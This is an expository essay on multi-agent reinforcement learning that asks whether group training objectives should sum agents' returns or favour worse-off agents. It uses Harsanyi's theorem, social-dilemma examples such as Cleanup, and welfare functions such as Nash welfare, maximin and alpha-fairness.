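# Should multi-agent AI training objectives be non-additive across agents?

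## What it means for a group objective to be additive

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent can be a program that controls a traffic light, a warehouse robot, a video game character, or a language model that works alongside other models. Each agent observes something of its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase that reward. A change that raises one agent's reward may lower another's, so a designer who wants the whole group to do well has to decide how to combine the rewards.

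Most designers add up the agents' returns. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer et al., 2020) describes a total, or a single reward common to all agents, as the usual approach in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. Economists have studied the same choice for much longer, as the problem of how to judge a society from the welfare of its members. They call the total the utilitarian social welfare function and have developed many alternatives to it. For example, a designer could try to raise the return of whichever agent does worst, or give extra weight to agents that have fallen behind. Whether one of these alternatives should replace the sum is a real question, but much of the argument about it concerns something other than the sum, so the terms need to be defined first.

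### Agents, rewards and returns

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each time step, every agent picks an action, the environment's current state and the agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares this with the single-agent model and finds only two differences. The single action becomes a tuple with one action per agent, and the single reward becomes a list with one reward per agent. On this account, everything hard about the multi-agent case follows from those two changes.

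An agent's return is the reward it collects over an episode, usually with a discount on later rewards:

Rᵢ = rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + …

where rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Chance plays a part, so the same behaviour can yield different returns in different episodes, and the average over chance is the expected return. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A joint policy is the policies of all the agents taken together, and each agent's expected return depends on the whole of it.

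A joint policy therefore produces a list of returns, and lists have no natural order from best to worst. A group objective is a function W that turns the list into one number, so that a designer can identify the best joint policy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) argues that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives. It reports several side by side, including the collective return, which is a total, and an equality score, which is one minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality). Several numbers can be used to describe a group, but a search for the best joint policy requires a single number by which to compare the candidates.

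*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) sorts multi-agent problems by their rewards: cooperative if all agents receive the same reward, competitive if one agent's win is another's loss, and mixed if the rewards are not restricted in either way. The identical reward that all agents receive in the cooperative setting is a team reward. It may be a sum of individual rewards, in which case whoever wrote it has already chosen how to combine the agents' returns, or it may have no individual parts, such as a reward for whether the team won.

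### Three different additions

Addition turns up in three places in this model, and only one of them is in dispute.

Each agent's return is the sum of its own rewards over time. An objective such as "raise the worst-off agent's return" doesn't change how those returns are calculated.

A group objective is additive across agents when the designer sets W = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ, where Rᵢ is agent i's return. The designer can then add up the group's rewards at each step and sum over the steps, or compute each agent's return first, and get the same total. The order can matter for other objectives, such as the smallest return. Suppose two agents receive rewards of (10, 0) at the first step and (0, 10) at the second, with no discount. Each agent's return is 10, so the smallest return is 10, but the smallest reward at each step is 0, and those sum to 0. Taking turns gives the agents equal returns over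 the episode even though one of them gets everything at each step. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier methods for rewarding fairness at each instant and neglecting the whole course of play.

Some learning algorithms also contain a sum. Value-decomposition networks estimate the value of the team's actions as a sum of one term per agent, though the team score itself need not be a sum. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test games, includes them as a comparison method. If the sum fits badly, the remedy is a better way of dividing the score among the learners, and the score itself doesn't have to change.

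### Selfish training is not the sum

Papers in this field often say that agents trained on "individual rewards" fail. The phrase usually means selfish training, in which agent 1 maximises R₁, agent 2 maximises R₂, and neither agent maximises the total. Maximising the sum is a different objective, and it can require an agent to give up some of its own return.

Pigou's network, a traffic example that Garrido-Merchán uses, shows how selfish choices can fail to minimise total travel time. Drivers choose between two roads. One always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes x, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so selfish drivers all take it and each spends 1 unit. A planner minimising the total would send half the drivers down each road, for an average of 0.75. The ratio of the selfish average to the planner's, 4/3, is called the price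 of anarchy, and it measures how much is lost by letting each agent pursue its own interest. We learn that the selfish outcome is worse by adding up the drivers' times, so the example doesn't count against adding.

Social dilemmas have the same structure. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting then earns a player more whatever the other does. A player may defect out of greed, because 5 beats 3, or out of fear, because 1 beats 0, and either motive is enough for a dilemma. Xu and colleagues list the inequalities that define such games. One of them treats the group's interest as a sum, since it requires two cooperators to earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector (6 against 5 here).

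The best-known test of this is Cleanup, a video game described by Hughes and colleagues. Five agents share a grid that has an apple field and, some distance away, a river. An agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and nothing for cleaning the river. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability one half, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and none grow once it reaches 40%. Each episode begins at that level, so nobody earns anything until an agent leaves the field to clean. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the target's. Later researchers have used four, seven or ten agents and different maps, so apple counts are hard to compare across papers.

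The temptation in Cleanup is mostly greed. In the SocialJax version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by picking apples. People respond to the same incentives. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) reports an experiment in which people played the game. Within a group, those who contributed less earned more, but groups that contributed more collected more apples.

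Selfish training does very badly here. The baseline agents of Hughes and colleagues, each of which learned from its own reward, failed to find a good outcome for the group. In Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup, the mean return was 0 when each agent learned from its own reward and 970 when every agent learned from the total, and the total beat individual reward in all nine of their games. (Return in Cleanup rose further, to 1,780, when each agent counted the others' rewards at half the weight of its own. That result concerns how well agents learn from a given signal, and performance was still measured by how much they collected, not how they shared it.) *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which studies agents whose policies are programs, states in game-theoretic terms that cooperation in these games is the outcome of joint optimisation and that individual rationality does not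 sustain it. The dead orchard is therefore evidence for adding up returns, not against it.

The distinction also affects how to read experiments on fairness. Hughes and colleagues compared inequality-averse agents with selfish ones. They left out agents that maximise joint utility, partly on the ground that such a comparison assumes away the emergence of altruism, which they wanted to study. That was reasonable for their question, but it means they showed only a gain over selfishness. Whether a fairness term also beats maximising the sum needs a separate test.

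One complaint does apply to the sum itself, because a total of apples does not show how the agents divided the work or the apples. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-agent Cleanup in which training on the collective reward led to sharply unequal roles. One agent learned to monopolise the apples, while another mainly cleaned. Current language models also divide the work unequally, even without being trained on the collective reward in the game. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five models a harder Cleanup with hidden rules about which tools remove which waste, and found that fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In a team of mixed models, one cooperative agent could keep the orchard going, but this lowered its own return.

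### Three joint policies and five ways to rank them

Suppose that training could end in any of three joint policies, and that each would give three agents the following returns for certain. Policy A gives (10, 10, 1), policy B gives (6, 6, 6) and policy C gives (12, 4, 3). One might picture A as a Cleanup group with two harvesters and a cleaner who hardly ever reaches the orchard, and B as a group that takes turns. Suppose also that a unit of return means the same thing for every agent, which is a large assumption in practice. Five group objectives then give these scores:

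| Group objective | A (10, 10, 1) | B (6, 6, 6) | C (12, 4, 3) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 18 | 19 | A, C, B |
| Sum of logarithms | 4.61 | 5.38 | 4.97 | B, C, A |
| Minimum (maximin) | 1 | 6 | 3 | B, C, A |
| Rank weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 from worst to best | 5.50 | 6.00 | 4.83 | B, A, C |
| Maximum | 10 | 6 | 12 | C, A, B |

B ranks last under the sum because its total is 3 units lower than A's. It ranks first under the sum of logarithms because a logarithm rises faster at low values than at high ones. Raising the third agent's return from 1 to 6 adds 1.79, while lowering the other two from 10 to 6 subtracts only 0.51 each. Multiplying the returns gives the same ranking as summing their logarithms (the products are 100, 216 and 144 for A, B and C), and this product is called Nash welfare.

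The rank-weighted score, an example of a generalized Gini objective, sorts the returns from worst to best before weighting them. For A that gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × 10 = 5.5. A beats C here because A's middle agent has 10 and C's has only 4, though A loses to C under the logarithms and the minimum. So objectives that favour worse-off agents can agree on the best policy but rank the others differently. The maximum is also non-additive, but it ranks the equal policy last. It might suit a search in which only the best attempt counts, but not a goal of fairness. We can therefore tell little about how an objective treats the worst-off agents just from knowing that it is non-additive.

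An additive objective is a plain or weighted sum, W = w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ, with each agent's weight fixed in advance. If a designer gave the third agent a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, B would rank first (30, against 25 for C and 23 for A), but the third agent would keep the extra weight even if another agent became the worst off.

The sum of returns belongs to a wider class of separable objectives. An objective is separable if its ranking of any two options does not depend on the returns of agents who get the same return in both. The sum of the logarithms of returns is also separable. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), a paper on fairness in automated decisions, cites a converse theorem from welfare economics. If an objective is continuous, rises with each agent's return, treats all agents alike and is separable, then one can write it as u(R₁) + … + u(Rₙ) for some function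 u. The paper calls this whole family "additive", which often causes confusion because someone can defend an "additive" objective in this broad sense and still reject the plain sum.

Under a non-separable objective, the value of a gain to one agent depends on how the others fare. With the same weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for example, giving one more unit to an agent that has 5 adds 1/2 to the score if the other two have 8 and 9, but 1/6 if they have 1 and 2.

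Two principles from economics help sort the candidates. The Pareto principle requires the group objective to rise if every agent does at least as well and one does better. Zimmer and colleagues justify it by noting that, without some efficiency requirement, nothing for everyone would be as good as 100 for everyone. The sum, the logarithms (for positive returns) and the rank weights satisfy the principle. The minimum does not, because raising the first agent's return in A from 10 to 12 leaves the score at 1. The Pareto principle does not rank A, B and C, because each is worse than each of the others for at least one agent.

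The transfer principle, or Pigou-Dalton principle, concerns equality. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a transfer as moving payoff from a richer party to a poorer one without reversing their order. For example, moving 2 units from the first agent in C to the third changes (12, 4, 3) to (10, 4, 5). The sum stays at 19. The sum of logarithms rises from 4.97 to 5.30, the minimum from 3 to 4 and the rank-weighted score from 4.83 to 5.33, while the maximum drops from 12 to 10. In its weak form, the principle requires only that such a transfer not lower the objective, so the sum satisfies it. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires a strict increase, which the sum fails because moving a fixed amount from one agent to another does not change it. Much of the dispute over additivity is about whether this insensitivity to transfers is a fault.

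### One controller or several learners

Much of the literature on these objectives studies a single learner. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, one agent receives a list of rewards, one for each user it serves. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise states its fairness conditions for users. Zimmer and colleagues consider several agents serving several users, and treat fairness among agents as the special case in which each agent serves exactly one user.

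Results about how to rank lists of returns carry over unchanged to several learners. The table of scores for A, B and C would be the same if the scores belonged to three customers of one machine. Results about the best achievable outcome also carry over if a central planner sees the full state and chooses every agent's action, because that planner is a single controller with a larger set of actions. For a shared reward, Garrido-Merchán states as an exact result that the planner's best value equals the best value any joint policy can reach.

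The equivalence does not extend to learning. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two agents share one payoff and have three actions each. They get 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. A mix of the first and second gives them −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. A central controller immediately chooses the first action for both agents and gets 10. But an agent whose partner is still choosing at random can expect −3.3 from the first action, −4.7 from the second and +1.3 from the third, so two independent learners settle on the third and get 4, even though they fully share the right objective.

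Non-additive objectives require further information, because the weight on one agent's improvement depends on returns, often those of other agents. Zimmer and colleagues note that decentralised agents generally cannot compute the correct direction of improvement for the group. Their method approximates it from estimates that the agents share, each of which ignores the effects of the other agents. Users in the one-controller set-up only receive returns, whereas agents in Cleanup also make choices, such as staying in the orchard. A theorem about one fair controller therefore applies to a group of learners only if each of them is trying to raise the group objective.

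## The case for adding up the returns

Utilitarian philosophers have long held that a society does best when its members' total well-being is greatest. But Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick gave little argument for adding in particular, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955, and it remains the best theoretical reason for a designer to add up returns. Sums also have practical advantages. Ordinary learning algorithms can maximise them without modification, and agents trained to maximise the sum aren't tempted to gain at the group's expense in a social dilemma.

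### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns choices between risky options. A joint policy is a risky option, because chance affects the returns that it yields. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent ranks options by expected utility. That is, there is a number for how good each outcome is for the agent, and the agent prefers the option with the higher average number.
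- The group objective also ranks options by the expected value of some score, W.
- The group objective respects unanimity. If every agent finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some agent also finds it strictly better, the group ranks it higher.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, W = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that the strict half of the unanimity condition makes the weights positive. If the condition required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are, some weights could be negative.

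The first assumption needs little argument in reinforcement learning. Training pushes each agent towards a higher expected return, so an agent's return serves as its utility. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for this setting, where the options are the possible futures that follow from a state and a policy. Pitis adds that the weights have to be the same in every state and under every policy, so a designer can't raise an agent's weight halfway through an episode because that agent has had bad luck.

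### Why the score has to be a sum

Two agents are enough to show the reasoning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with two people and some fruit, but returns work just as well. Write W(x, y) for the group's score when agent 1 gets x and agent 2 gets y, and set W(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two joint policies whose results depend on the toss of a coin:

| Joint policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
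| Shared luck | (x, y) | (0, 0) |
| Separate luck | (x, 0) | (0, y) |

Agent 1 has an even chance of x under both policies, and agent 2 has an even chance of y. Neither agent has any reason to prefer one policy to the other, so the group objective must rank them equally. Since it ranks options by expected score,

½ W(x, y) + ½ W(0, 0) = ½ W(x, 0) + ½ W(0, y),

and therefore W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y). The score splits into one part for each agent.

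Each agent's part of W must also be linear. Agent 1 is indifferent between a certain return of 4 and a 40% chance of 10, with 0 otherwise. If agent 2 gets 0 either way, the group must be indifferent too, so W(4, 0) is 40% of W(10, 0). The same reasoning applies to every other return, so W(x, 0) is a fixed weight times x. Agent 2's part is linear for the same reason, which gives W(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y.

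The crucial step is comparing cases where agents have good luck together with cases where they have it separately. An agent that cares only about its own return doesn't mind whether its good luck coincides with another agent's. If this is true of every agent, unanimity requires the group objective to ignore such coincidences too, which means it must be additive across agents.

Harsanyi had another argument, which Mongin and Pivato call the impartial observer theorem. Someone must choose a joint policy without knowing which agent they will be, with an equal chance of being each. If they maximise expected utility, they will choose the policy with the highest average return. Among the three policies in the previous section's table, that is A (10, 10, 1), with an expected return of 7, compared with 6.33 for C (12, 4, 3) and 6 for B (6, 6, 6). John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue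 for maximin, because he rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility in that situation.

### What a non-additive objective gives up

The theorem implies that if an objective isn't a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, at least one of the three assumptions is false.

Maximin, which maximizes the lowest return among the agents, can favor a policy that every agent likes less. Suppose that under joint policy P a coin toss gives both agents 10 or both agents 0, and that under Q it decides which agent gets 11 and which gets 0. Each agent expects 5 from P and 5.5 from Q, so both prefer Q. If the designer takes the minimum in each outcome and then averages, P scores 5 and Q scores 0. If the designer instead takes the minimum of the expected returns, Q scores higher, 5.5 to 5, but the group objective no longer ranks options by expected score. It gives 0 to the outcome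 (11, 0) and 0 to (0, 11), but 5.5 to a coin toss between them, whose expected score is 0. Adding up the returns avoids this choice, because the expected total always equals the total of the expected returns.

Adding logarithms of returns can lead to a choice that every agent likes less, even when the agents are equal. Suppose two agents always receive the same return, and they can have either 6 for certain or a coin toss between 1 and 16. Both prefer the toss, which has an average of 8.5. But the expected sum of logarithms is higher for the certain 6, at 1.79 per agent compared with 1.39 for the toss. The logarithm was meant to protect an agent that falls behind, but here neither agent is behind, and it only makes the choice more cautious than they want. Pitis makes the general point that if the agents' values and the group's score are all expected utilities, any transformation applied to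 the agents' values before adding must be linear.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group's ranking stays close to a weighted sum even when it violates unanimity by a small amount.

Harsanyi saw the theorem as a vindication of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, think it is more accurately read as exposing a tension between rationality, unanimity about risky options and equity. Someone who is confident that equality matters can reject one of the assumptions instead of accepting the conclusion, and many economists have done so. But the theorem does rule out combining all three assumptions with a non-additive objective.

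A fourth, less visible assumption is that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people have different beliefs as well as different utilities, and they agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options, no expected-utility score for the group can respect unanimity. This matters when agents act for people who disagree about the facts, but less when a designer trains every agent in one simulator, since the simulator fixes the probabilities for all of them.

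### A sum of rewards is itself a reward

The practical case starts from simple algebra. The order of adding doesn't affect the total, provided that all agents have the same discount factor:

R₁ + … + Rₙ = [r₁(0) + … + rₙ(0)] + γ [r₁(1) + … + rₙ(1)] + …

The right-hand side is the discounted return of a single reward signal, which is what reinforcement learning algorithms are built to maximise. A central controller's best action then depends on the current state, not on how much each agent has earned so far.

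Under most objectives other than the plain sum, the best action can depend on what each agent has already received. Suppose two agents have running totals of 10 and 2, and on the last step a controller can give one more unit to either. If the objective gives a weight of 2/3 to the worse-off agent and 1/3 to the better-off one, helping the second agent scores 5.33 and helping the first scores 5. If the totals were 2 and 10, the controller should help the first agent instead. Under the plain sum, both choices score 13 in either case, so the controller doesn't need to remember the totals. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this dependence by adding the running totals to the state and rewarding each action by how much it raises the group's score, which turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a larger state.

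Engineers can also maximize a sum separately for each independent group of agents. Suppose a company runs robots in two warehouses that share no stock, orders or staff. Training each team on its own is enough to maximize the total return. But to raise the lowest return, engineers need to know where the worst-off robot is, because an improvement in one warehouse may not raise that minimum until they have fixed a problem in the other.

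When every agent receives the total, the game belongs to a class that planning researchers already know well. Garrido-Merchán points out that a game with a common payoff and partial observation is identical to a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a team whose members see different things. Any single team reward would have this advantage, but the designer can build this one by adding up existing rewards. Separate learners can still fail to coordinate, as they did in the earlier game with three actions.

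Pitis found an important exception to the simple algebra when discount factors differ. In one example, one objective rewards play with 0.5 per step and has a discount factor of 0.5, while the other rewards work with 0.3 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 1.00 for playing forever. The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the comparison is the same tomorrow, so an agent that replans each day ends up playing forever, which has the lowest total of the three. Pitis proves that no ordinary reward can combine objectives with arbitrary discount factors while keeping plans consistent over time and satisfying Harsanyi's assumptions. Enlarging the state solves the problem but adds one parameter per objective. The problem doesn't arise for designers who use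 a single discount factor for all agents, as most do.

### How the sum repairs a social dilemma

If each player in the earlier two-player dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, adds w times the other's payoff to its own, then cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 + 3w and defecting yields 5. Cooperation is at least as good once w reaches 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5w and defecting yields 1 + w, so cooperation is at least as good once w reaches 1/4. Overcoming greed therefore takes a larger weight than overcoming fear in this game, and from w = 2/3 upwards cooperation is dominant, meaning at least as good whatever the other player does.

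| Own move, other's move | w = 0 | w = 2/3 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |

In the last column each player maximises the total. Switching from defection to cooperation always raises that total, from 2 to 5 or from 5 to 6, so each player does best to cooperate whatever the other does. A team reward equal to the smaller payoff would be less reliable. It would be 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 if only one player cooperates. If both players were defecting, either one would lower the reward by cooperating alone. Multiplying the payoffs has the same defect, with rewards of 9, 1 and 0. A central planner would choose mutual cooperation under all three objectives, but the total is the only one of the three that makes cooperation dominant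 for separate learners.

This depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 7, exploitation would produce a higher total than mutual cooperation, so maximising the total would mean keeping the exploitation.

Reward exchange is a way to achieve the same thing by sharing. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), Willis, Du and colleagues have each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extend the method to games that unfold over many steps. With n agents, agent i's return after the exchange is

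R′ᵢ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' returns).

The scheme is additive in two respects. Each agent's new return is a fixed-weight sum of the original returns, and the new returns add up to the old total, because whatever one agent gives away goes to the others. At s = 1/n, each agent receives an equal share of the total, which amounts to a team reward. For two players, keeping a share s has the same effect on behaviour as putting a weight of (1 − s)/s on the other's payoff, so the weight of 2/3 in the game above corresponds to keeping 60%.

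Willis and colleagues measure how severe a dilemma is by the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while still finding it best to cooperate. They call this share the self-interest level. In their 2023 paper, it is 75% for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector earns 4 instead of 5. They also show that players can sometimes keep more if they choose who receives the rest. In one three-player game, cooperating gives 3 to the next player in a circle, while defecting gives 1 to oneself. If each player splits what it gives away equally between the other two, it can keep only 60%, because half goes to a player whose choices don't affect it. If it gives only to the player who can help it, it can keep 75%. The 2025 paper's estimates for two dilemmas with seven learning agents, including a version of Cleanup, lie between 0.25 and 0.33, well above the 1/7 that each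 agent would keep under a team reward.

Sharing can also answer the complaint that the sum ignores distribution. Policy A (10, 10, 1) has the highest total of the three, 21, and if the agents could divide it equally, each would have 7, more than the 6 each gets under policy B. Whenever returns can move freely between agents, any objective that satisfies the Pareto principle will favour the largest total, and the only remaining question is how to divide it. But free movement is a strong condition. Willis and colleagues assume binding agreements and a common currency that all players value equally. In their Cleanup recordings, one agent became a full-time cleaner after training with reward exchange. It harvested no apples and received only a share of the training reward for each one, so if the apples were food, it would have had none to eat.

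### Do Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism, and John Weymark later made the objection precise. The objection is that utility numbers derived from choices between gambles need not measure how much good an outcome does someone. Suppose a person prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. We could give them utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.6 for $500 and 1 for $1,000. The first $500 then adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.4, but this doesn't show that the first does them more good. If we cube the expected utility of every option, the person's ranking of the options stays the same, but the first $500 now adds 0.22 and the second adds 0.78. Under expected utility theory, the only reason to prefer the original numbers is that they let us calculate the value of a gamble as an average.

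Suppose the cubed numbers are the true measure of welfare for this person and everyone else. The sum in Harsanyi's theorem is still a sum of the original utilities, which are the cube roots of welfare. In that sum, a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone with low welfare. Someone can therefore accept every assumption of the theorem and still reject the claim that we should add up welfare.

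Harsanyi replied that Sen's position would have us add up the utilities as good utilitarians do but refuse to call them welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but argues that the point had little substance. On Greaves's account, words such as "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but not whether the gap between two lives was exactly twice some other gap. Harsanyi proposed one way to make the idea exact, and the dispute over whether it captures "real" well-being, which Greaves calls "a semantic storm in a teacup", is about words.

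The philosopher John Broome took the related view that amounts of good get their meaning from how we weigh them against each other. Nebel, who quotes Broome in an online discussion, disagrees and would prefer an independent way of comparing people's well-being. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark had overlooked, but doesn't think it settles the normative question. Mongin and Pivato take a position between the two camps. They observe that the critics have shown only that these utilities might not measure welfare, though some critics write as if they had shown that the utilities don't. Even if the objection succeeds, the result is still a sum of transformed utilities, so trade-offs within one group of people still don't depend on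 how everyone else fares.

I think the objection has less force when a designer invents the rewards. An agent that collects apples in a video game has no hidden level of welfare that its return could misrepresent, and it is trained to maximise expected return. By the theorem, the group's attitude to inequality then follows from the agents' attitude to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber make this point about incomes and consider it a drawback. If agents are neutral about risk in their returns, the group must be neutral about inequality in those returns. If the designer instead trained each agent to maximise the expected logarithm of its return, the theorem would recommend a sum of logarithms. Sen's question still applies in full when returns stand in for the welfare of real people.

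Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open. Greaves accepts that it establishes at most a weighted sum, because utilities worked out separately for each person have no common unit. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, obtain equal weights by also requiring that the group's ranking stay the same when agents swap preferences, and by limiting how far options outside the current choice can influence it. The resulting rule rescales each agent's utilities so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, then adds them. If the three policies are the only options, A scores 1.67, C 1.40 and B 1.33, the same order as under the plain sum. Multiplying one agent's returns by a hundred would leave these scores unchanged, but that agent would dominate the plain sum.

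## The case for favouring worse-off agents

Maximising the sum of returns resolves a social dilemma only if mutual cooperation produces the highest total. In a variant of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 7 and leaves the cooperator with 1. The total is 8 when one agent exploits the other and only 6 when both cooperate, so if both agents maximise the sum, one will exploit the other. Xu and colleagues exclude such games from their definition of a social dilemma, but a real task could have payoffs like these.

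### Taking turns

If the same two players meet again and again, they can take turns at defecting, and each then averages 4 per round. The possible patterns of play compare as follows, with all returns averaged per round:

| Pattern of play | Returns | Sum | Product (Nash welfare) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent always exploits the other | (7, 1) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| The agents take turns | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
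| Both always cooperate | (3, 3) | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Both always defect | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Summing returns scores turn-taking the same as a pattern in which one agent always loses. Nash welfare and maximin both rank turn-taking first, without lowering the total. Discounting makes the turn-taking returns slightly unequal, because the agent that defects first gets its 7 sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, turn-taking gives returns of 41.6 and 38.4, while permanent exploitation gives 70 and 10, for a total of 80 in each case.

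Summing rewards and breaking ties in favour of equality would protect the worse-off agent only when the totals are exactly equal, and a small change in rewards can remove the tie. If one agent earned 7.1 instead of 7 when it exploited the other, the total per round would be 8.1 if it did so every round and would average 8.05 if the agents took turns. The sum would then favour permanent exploitation for a gain of 0.05 per round, although the exploited agent's average would drop from 4 to 1.

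Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example. Two people want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. Whoever chooses first gets 2 and the other gets 1, so the total is 3 either way. Taking turns to choose first makes the smaller of their two returns as large as possible. In their method, a separate learning agent called a mediator tracks what each agent has earned so far and decides who chooses first.

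Some such record is necessary, because a policy that reacts only to the current situation can't alternate if every round looks the same. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows that policies with access to past rewards can be fairer than policies without it, and that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones. In the game above, a shared coin toss before each round would also give both agents an average of 4.

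Selfish agents sometimes start taking turns on their own. *How individuals learn to take turns* models drivers who repeatedly choose between two routes and may switch their response when its payoff is below their recent average, and the simulated pairs come to alternate. *Cooperation Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) considers prisoner's dilemmas in which one player exploiting the other yields a higher total payoff than mutual cooperation, and finds that players can sustain alternation if they value the future enough. With the payoffs used here, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough if any deviation is punished with permanent mutual defection. But mutual defection is also stable among selfish players, so a designer can't count on them to find the better pattern.

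If the agents meet only once, they can't take turns, so the designer has to choose between a higher total and a higher payoff for the worse-off agent. Nash welfare (9 against 7) and maximin (3 against 1) both rank mutual cooperation above exploitation, although the total drops from 8 to 6. Nash welfare also gives separate learners an incentive to cooperate. If each receives the product of the payoffs as a team reward, cooperating raises that reward from 7 to 9 against a cooperator and from 4 to 7 against a defector. The product didn't give this incentive in the earlier dilemma because the exploited player earned 0 there.

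### Alpha-fairness

Once a designer decides to favour worse-off agents, the question is by how much. Network engineers who had to divide bandwidth among users developed a family of objectives, called alpha-fairness, that makes this a matter of setting one number, the curvature c:

W = R₁^(1−c)/(1−c) + … + Rₙ^(1−c)/(1−c)

At c = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so a sum of logarithms replaces it. Setting c = 0 gives the plain sum, c = 1 gives Nash welfare, and very large values of c come close to maximin. A small gain to an agent's return R raises W by about 1/R^c times that gain. If one agent's return is half another's, a small gain to the first therefore counts twice as much at c = 1 and four times as much at c = 2.

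The returns (7, 1) show how quickly the priority grows:

| Curvature c | Weight on a gain to the agent with 1, relative to the agent with 7 | Equal return for both that would be as good as (7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 49 | 1.75 |
| Very large | Very large | Close to 1 |

A designer who chooses c = 1 would therefore accept an equal split of any total above 5.3 in place of a total of 8. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it beats one-off exploitation once c exceeds about 0.73. Any c above 0 is enough to favour turn-taking in the repeated game.

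Many other functions also rise more slowly at higher returns, but *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* gives the reason for using powers and logarithms. If an objective is separable, meets the usual conditions of continuity and equal treatment, and keeps the same rankings when we multiply every agent's return by the same positive number, as when converting dollars to cents, then it must be a sum of powers or of logarithms. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out a further advantage of Nash welfare, which is that its rankings don't change even if we rescale only one agent's returns.

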